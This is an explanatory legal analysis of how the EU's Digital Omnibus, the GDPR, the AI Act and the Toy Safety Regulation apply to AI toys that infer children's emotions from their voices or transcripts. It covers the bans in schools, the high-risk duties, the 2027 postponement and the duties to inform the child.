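The EU may soon change its rules on AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would state expressly that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. National governments in the Council of the EU at first resisted. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May deleted the provision. It returned as Article 88bis under the Irish presidency, and the Council announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

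The GDPR has not changed yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February and that the institutions will then negotiate a final text. That date may slip, since Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found Parliament's political groups still far apart in October.

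Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interests, rather than consent, to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Many already do so, but the law on it is disputed. Cornelißen thinks companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because the legitimate-interests basis requires it. The campaign group noyb (2026), in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, reads the same text as an automatic presumption in the companies' favour. The difference matters for children because the GDPR protects them here only by giving their interests extra weight in that comparison. If the law presumed the outcome, the extra weight would have little effect.

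ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, raised this problem before the vote in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). It criticised a leaked September draft for dropping safeguards that the Commission had proposed, including an exclusion for children. It acknowledged that Article 6 would still refer to children, but considered this too weak, partly because countries interpret the GDPR differently. "Exclusion" may overstate what children lost. The corresponding recital in the Council's June draft allowed reliance on legitimate interests except where a person's rights override them, "in particular where the data subject is a child". That is almost the wording of Article 6, which has always left the decision to a balancing test. Repeating it beside the new permission would still have helped parents, because a company could not then argue that the newer, more specific rule had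 left children out on purpose.

The Council's text refers to safeguards and to the right to object. According to Cornelißen, these would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This would be a modest gain, because the general right to object does not currently cover processing under a contract. noyb answers that companies already have these duties and that the references add nothing of substance. Neither Cornelißen nor noyb describes an unconditional opt-out or a separate rule for children's conversations.

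Article 88bis would come with a narrow exception for sensitive data. Health information could remain in training data only if it got there incidentally, and a company that found it would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council's June draft expressly excluded from this exception sensitive data that people give directly to an AI system while using it. If that exclusion survives, a toy maker could not rely on the exception for what a child tells her toy about her illness. Even without the exclusion, a company that invites children to talk about their feelings would find it hard to argue that it collected any sensitive data they reveal incidentally.

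A less noticed change could matter more to children. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the definition of personal data after EU privacy regulators objected to the Commission's attempt to narrow it. But Cornelißen describes a new article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them, unless that recipient processes the data on the sender's behalf.

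If the toy maker replaced the girl's name with a number and sent the transcript to an AI company for the company to train its own models on, the toy maker would still have to explain this to her parents and give them a right to object. The AI company could argue that "Mummy and Daddy shout and I'm scared" was not personal data in its hands, and that it therefore had no duties to the family. That argument would fail if the rest of the transcript identified the family, but to challenge it, her parents would first have to find out which company had the transcript.

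## The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

Under the GDPR, the label "sad, 0.71" is the girl's personal data whether the toy maker's software inferred it from her voice or from her words. That difference matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans some uses of AI, puts others in a "high-risk" class with extra duties, and requires companies to tell people about certain others. All three kinds of rule apply to emotion recognition, but only when the software infers emotion from a person's body or behaviour.

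### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

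Under the Commission's interpretation, software identifies an emotion when it matches a voice or face to a pre-programmed pattern, and infers one when it works out the emotion in another way, such as through machine learning. The classifier in the invented example learned from labelled clips, so it infers emotions.

"Emotion" has a broad meaning in the Act. The introductory recitals give eleven examples, from happiness to contempt. The list is open, so a label of "afraid" would count even though fear is not on it. A company cannot avoid the rules by reporting an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Commission repeats this point in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

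The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, and it also excludes simply noticing an expression. Software that records a smile is outside the definition unless it concludes that the person is happy. Likewise, a baby monitor can report crying without becoming an emotion recognition system, but not "your baby is angry". A report of "hungry" probably falls outside, since hunger is a physical state, though the guidelines do not discuss it. If so, the rules on emotion recognition do not cover one of the least reliable claims a monitor can make, because software that sorts cries by cause performed close to chance in tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that tiredness and pain can look like emotions. A toy that labelled a child's voice "tired" would avoid rules that would apply if it labelled the same voice "sad".

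It is less clear what counts as an intention. The Act does not define the term, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that none of the examples in the recitals is clearly an intention. Software that judged from a child's voice that she was about to stop playing would probably qualify, since it would be predicting what she meant to do. A company that wanted to keep her playing would find that prediction more useful than the label "sad".

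The Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require that the data identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this difference confusing because, under one of the Act's recitals, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court read the GDPR's condition into the AI Act, a classifier that could tell "sad" from "happy" but not one child from another would fall outside the definition. The Commission's wider reading seems more likely to prevail, since the lawmakers left the identification requirement out of the definition.

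### One label from a voice, a transcript or both

According to the European Commission, inferring an emotion from written text does not involve biometric data. A toy maker's classifier that infers sadness from the sound of a child's voice is an emotion recognition system, but a language model that infers it from the transcript is not, even if both send the same result to the parents' app.

The guidelines' example concerns the tone of a written article, whereas a transcript began as a recording. A regulator could argue that speech recognition is itself technical processing of a voice, which would make the transcript biometric data. This argument is weak because the transcript keeps the words, which any child could have said, and discards the pitch and timing particular to the child who spoke.

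The line is much less clear for an audio-language model, which processes sound and the written prompt together. The definition depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use that its provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The legal blog post *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if nobody uses it in the high-risk way. The draft also leaves room to treat parts of a product as separate AI systems if they are genuinely separable.

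The maker of a toy that runs speech recognition, a text model and a voice classifier could remove the classifier and keep the rest, but an audio-language model has no separate classifier to remove. A maker that instructs such a model to name the child's emotion, or advertises a toy that "notices when your child is upset", makes emotion recognition one of the system's purposes. If the maker only wants a pleasant conversation and the model happens to answer a trembling voice more gently, the maker can argue that emotion recognition was never the purpose.

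The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban on emotion inference in schools and workplaces covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that transcribes meetings and also reports the speakers' moods. A footnote in the guidelines on the ban suggests that the ability to infer emotions may be enough for the ban to apply when a company puts a system on the market. Taken literally, this would cover nearly every voice assistant built on an audio-language model, which is probably more than the lawmakers intended.

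A regulator could at least test whether a toy uses tone of voice to infer emotion. An inspector could adapt Chen and colleagues' test of audio-language models by playing the same sentence to the toy in several tones. If the toy's emotion label changed with the tone, the voice would have contributed to it. If only the toy's reply changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because a toy that whispers back to a whispering child may be reacting to volume rather than feeling.

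### The ban in schools and workplaces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, unless the system serves a medical or safety purpose. The article does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from such data, to match the definition of emotion recognition systems in Article 3. Companies that break any of the bans in Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

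The lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban. They had serious doubts about the science, and they thought workers and students would find it hard to refuse. The second reason explains why the ban covers a call centre that analyses its employees' voices but not one that analyses its customers'.

Suppose a nursery buys the toy from the invented example, with software that labels moods from children's voices. The Commission reads "education institutions" broadly, to include public and private ones with pupils of any age. It says education authorities normally accredit these institutions, which may award certificates. A preschool within the national school system fits this description well, but a private playgroup for two-year-olds might not. A playgroup is still a workplace, but the toy's software would analyse staff voices only incidentally, and the Commission excludes this from the ban if it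 does not disadvantage the staff.

The ban does not apply at home if the parents chose the toy themselves. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning app with emotion recognition, which people may use on their own but schools may not require students to use. By the same reasoning, the ban would apply at home if a school required pupils to practise reading with the toy there. The Dutch data protection authority also considers that the ban covers distance learning.

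| Where the child uses the toy | "Sad" from her voice | "Sad" from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| At home, by her parents' choice | Allowed, with a duty to inform people and, from December 2027, high-risk duties | No emotion recognition rules |
| In a school, or a nursery that counts as an education institution | Banned | No emotion recognition rules |
| At home, because her school requires it | Banned | No emotion recognition rules |
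| In a clinic, as part of an examination | Allowed, with the same duties as at home | No emotion recognition rules |

The medical and safety exception is narrow. The Commission accepts therapeutic systems only if they are certified medical devices, and it limits "safety" to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft. Schools and employers must show an explicit need, limit the use and its duration, and not reuse the data. Neither general wellbeing monitoring nor the use of software in schools to detect depression qualifies. A hospital could therefore test a speech-based screening tool for childhood depression in its own clinic, but a school could not use the tool in a classroom.

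The Commission allows emotion recognition that assists autistic students. Glasses that help an autistic child identify the emotions on her classmates' faces could be allowed if they were a certified medical device, but an ordinary consumer device probably could not.

### Exploiting a child's age

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies at home as well as at school. It does not depend on biometric data, so a company that exploited a frightened child could not defend itself by showing that it had learned of her fear from a transcript.

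One of the European Commission's examples of what the ban covers is an AI toy that keeps children interested by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour to time unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The Commission also mentions AI that simulates human emotional responses in a way that leads children into unhealthy attachment. It says the ban does not affect AI toys in general.

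The company does not have to intend the harm, because a distorting effect is enough. The ban could therefore apply to a toy maker that simply kept whichever version of its toy children used longest. Its conditions are also easier to meet than those of the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), because nobody has to show that the child lost the ability to make an informed decision.

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. A single sad goodbye from a robot like Miko 3 is unlikely to cause it, but a toy that made a child anxious every night about leaving it, and made her lose sleep for months, might well. The Commission counts lost sleep, anxiety and reduced play with other people among the relevant harms, and recommends caution when the risk to children is uncertain. A regulator would still have to link the harm to the toy rather than to the child's other troubles.

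### High-risk duties from December 2027

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Providers can exempt some systems on that list by documenting that they pose no significant risk, but not systems that profile people, such as a toy that builds up a record of a child's moods. The Commission's draft also treats smartwatches that detect feelings while tracking heart rate as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

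Providers of high-risk systems have to meet requirements that touch many of the weaknesses found in tests on children's speech.

| Requirement | What a toy maker would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for foreseeable harms, including effects on people under 18, and reduce them |
| Data quality | Train and test on recordings that represent the children who will use the toy |
| Documentation and logs | Keep evidence of how the system works and what it did |
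| Instructions | State the accuracy, how the maker measured it, and any groups for whom the system works less well |
| Human oversight | Make it possible for a person to check, ignore or stop the output |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level, for which the Act gives no minimum |

The requirement on instructions could do the most good, because a maker could no longer advertise "92% accuracy" without saying what the figure measured. Under the data requirement, a maker that had tested only on acted adult speech would have to find children's recordings. Awkwardly, this also gives toy makers a respectable reason to collect more recordings of young children. The Act does not itself permit them to use a child's conversations for this, so they would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

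Before selling a system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the Act. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself. For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, it must involve an outside body in the assessment unless it has followed official technical standards in full.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers cited late technical standards, member states' delays in setting up the responsible authorities, and higher compliance costs than expected. These are real difficulties, because a small toy maker cannot follow standards that do not exist. But the delay also gives companies at least sixteen more months to sell emotion-reading toys to families without assessing the toys' accuracy under the Act.

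If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the starting date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A maker could launch a robot in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. But makers of chatbot toys tend to update their software often, and it's unclear whether replacing a toy's language model would count as a significant change if the emotion classifier stayed the same. The exemption does not cover the bans in Article 5.

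The same regulation added Article 4a, which is useful for disabled children. To check whether its software misreads autistic children, a provider needs to know which children in its tests are autistic, and this is health data. Article 4a allows providers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must protect the data, share them with nobody and delete them afterwards.

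The European Commission has not yet settled how it will interpret the high-risk categories. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the final version was due by the end of the year. Toy makers that rely on audio-language models have the most to gain from a clear answer on mixed systems.

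### High-risk toys and the toy safety rules

A toy can also be high-risk as a product under Article 6(1), whether or not it infers emotions. Its AI must be a safety component or the regulated product itself, and EU product law must require an outside body to assess the product. The high-risk rules for this group apply from 2 August 2028.

Few emotion features would qualify as safety components. The 2026 regulation narrowed the term to parts meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. This covers software that stops a robot from driving off a table, but not software that only makes the robot more pleasant to use. An emotion label shown in a parents' app belongs with the second kind. An alert for self-harm is closer to the first, since its purpose is to protect the child. Outside assessments required only because of radio interference also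 no longer count towards a product's high-risk status, which affects toys with wifi.

Where both routes apply to the same toy, the maker follows the assessment procedure in toy law. The regulation does not specify which starting date then applies to the emotion software. Annex III covers that software in any product, so a careful maker would plan for 2027.

In 2025 the EU adopted a Toy Safety Regulation to replace a 2009 directive. It deals mainly with chemicals, mechanical hazards and product information, but it also requires makers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. A maker might therefore have to examine a toy that discourages children from saying goodbye, even if the toy inferred no emotions. The regulation does not replace the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition.

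| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on emotion inference in schools and workplaces, and on exploiting children's vulnerability |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including toys |
| 1 August 2030 | New Toy Safety Regulation |

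### Who has to tell the child

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform everyone exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use AI for purely personal reasons are not deployers, so the girl's parents have no duty under the Act to tell her that the toy analyses her voice.

The duty may fall on the toy maker instead. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), whose text the Commission approved on 20 July, having authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. A company can be both provider and deployer, and a toy maker appears to be both if it runs the classifier on its own servers, chooses the list of emotions, stores the labels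 and decides what parents see. The same applies to a company in California or Mumbai if it foresees that people in the EU will use the results.

The Commission does not discuss a toy in a family home. Its closest example is a computer game that shows players a message before it starts, saying that it records their faces and captures their emotions. Since most people play games at home for fun, this suggests that the game company, not the player, has the duty to inform.

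The answer could change if the classifier ran on a chip inside the toy and sent nothing to the company. The maker would then only have sold the toy, and the family using it would be exempt. Possibly nobody would have to tell the child about the classifier, even though on-device processing protects her privacy best. A paid childminder who used the same toy at work would be a deployer and would have to tell the children.

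The deployer has to inform people about the system by the time they are first exposed to it, and the Commission specifically includes children. The notice does not have to explain why the company wants the information, because the GDPR already requires that. It does not have to be in writing either, so a toy could tell a six-year-old, "I listen to how your voice sounds and guess how you feel." A line in the parents' terms and conditions would not inform the child. The duty also covers software that analyses stored recordings later, so a maker could not avoid it by delaying the analysis.

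Other people in the room have the same right to be informed. If the classifier averages the parents' shouting into the girl's score, it exposes them to emotion recognition too. A toy that analyses a visiting friend also exposes the friend, who may arrive long after the toy's only announcement. A baby cannot understand any notice, and the Commission offers no separate rule for babies. In practice the parents would receive the information, as they do under most privacy laws.

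Parents may also not receive the accuracy figures, because the high-risk rules require providers to give instructions to deployers, and parents are not deployers. A provider that is its own deployer could technically comply by writing the instructions for itself. Consumer law might fill part of this gap, since the Commission considers that a companion app's AI functions may be an essential characteristic that a seller must disclose before purchase.

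A chatbot toy must also let people know that they are talking to AI, whether or not it recognises emotions. Article 50(1) places this duty on the provider, so it applies in the home regardless of who counts as a deployer. The Commission expects notices that children can understand, and periodic reminders where users may become attached. It does not consider a lifelike robotic pet obviously artificial. An industry code of practice covers some of the Act's transparency duties, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that it does not cover this duty or the one on emotion recognition.

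The new exemption for systems already on sale refers to the whole Act and makes an exception only for the bans in Article 5, so the maker of an existing emotion-reading toy could claim that it also removes the duty to inform. That reading would free every emotion recognition system now on the market from the duty. The Commission's guidelines do not support it, since they treat the duty as applying from 2 August 2026.

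### Calls for a full ban and for lighter rules

The EU's data protection regulators wanted a much wider ban. When the Act was still a proposal, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it except for specific health and research uses.

Their position has some force where children are concerned. The lawmakers based the ban partly on doubts about reliability, specificity and generalisability, three of the conditions that Barrett and colleagues examined. Those doubts apply as much to a classifier used at home as to one used at school. The argument about power also applies to a six-year-old, who depends on her parents and does not know that a company is analysing her voice.

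Defenders of the narrower ban can answer that a school can punish or exclude a pupil because of a wrong label, while parents who get a wrong label from a toy can ask their child what happened or stop using the toy. A general ban would also cover assistive devices and monitors unless lawmakers wrote good exceptions. These points are reasonable for adults and attentive parents, but weaker for a frightened child whose parents trust the app. The main alternative to a ban, the high-risk duties, also does not yet apply.

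Companies complain that the duties are too heavy. A small firm whose toy slows down when a child sounds frustrated would face the same class of duties as the seller of a system that screens faces at a border. Lawmakers partly accepted the complaint about cost when they delayed the rules and simplified the paperwork for smaller companies, but they kept emotion recognition on the high-risk list. A maker that finds the duties too heavy can remove the voice classifier, and its toy can still comfort a child who says she is scared.

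The rules are weakest here, because a company can avoid them by inferring feelings from transcripts instead of voices. To do this over weeks or months, it has to keep what the child said. The distinction between words and voice makes some sense for adults, who can usually choose their words more easily than they can control their voices, but young children aren't very careful with either. The girl's sentence about her parents revealed more than her tone did, yet the Act's emotion rules would apply only to her tone.
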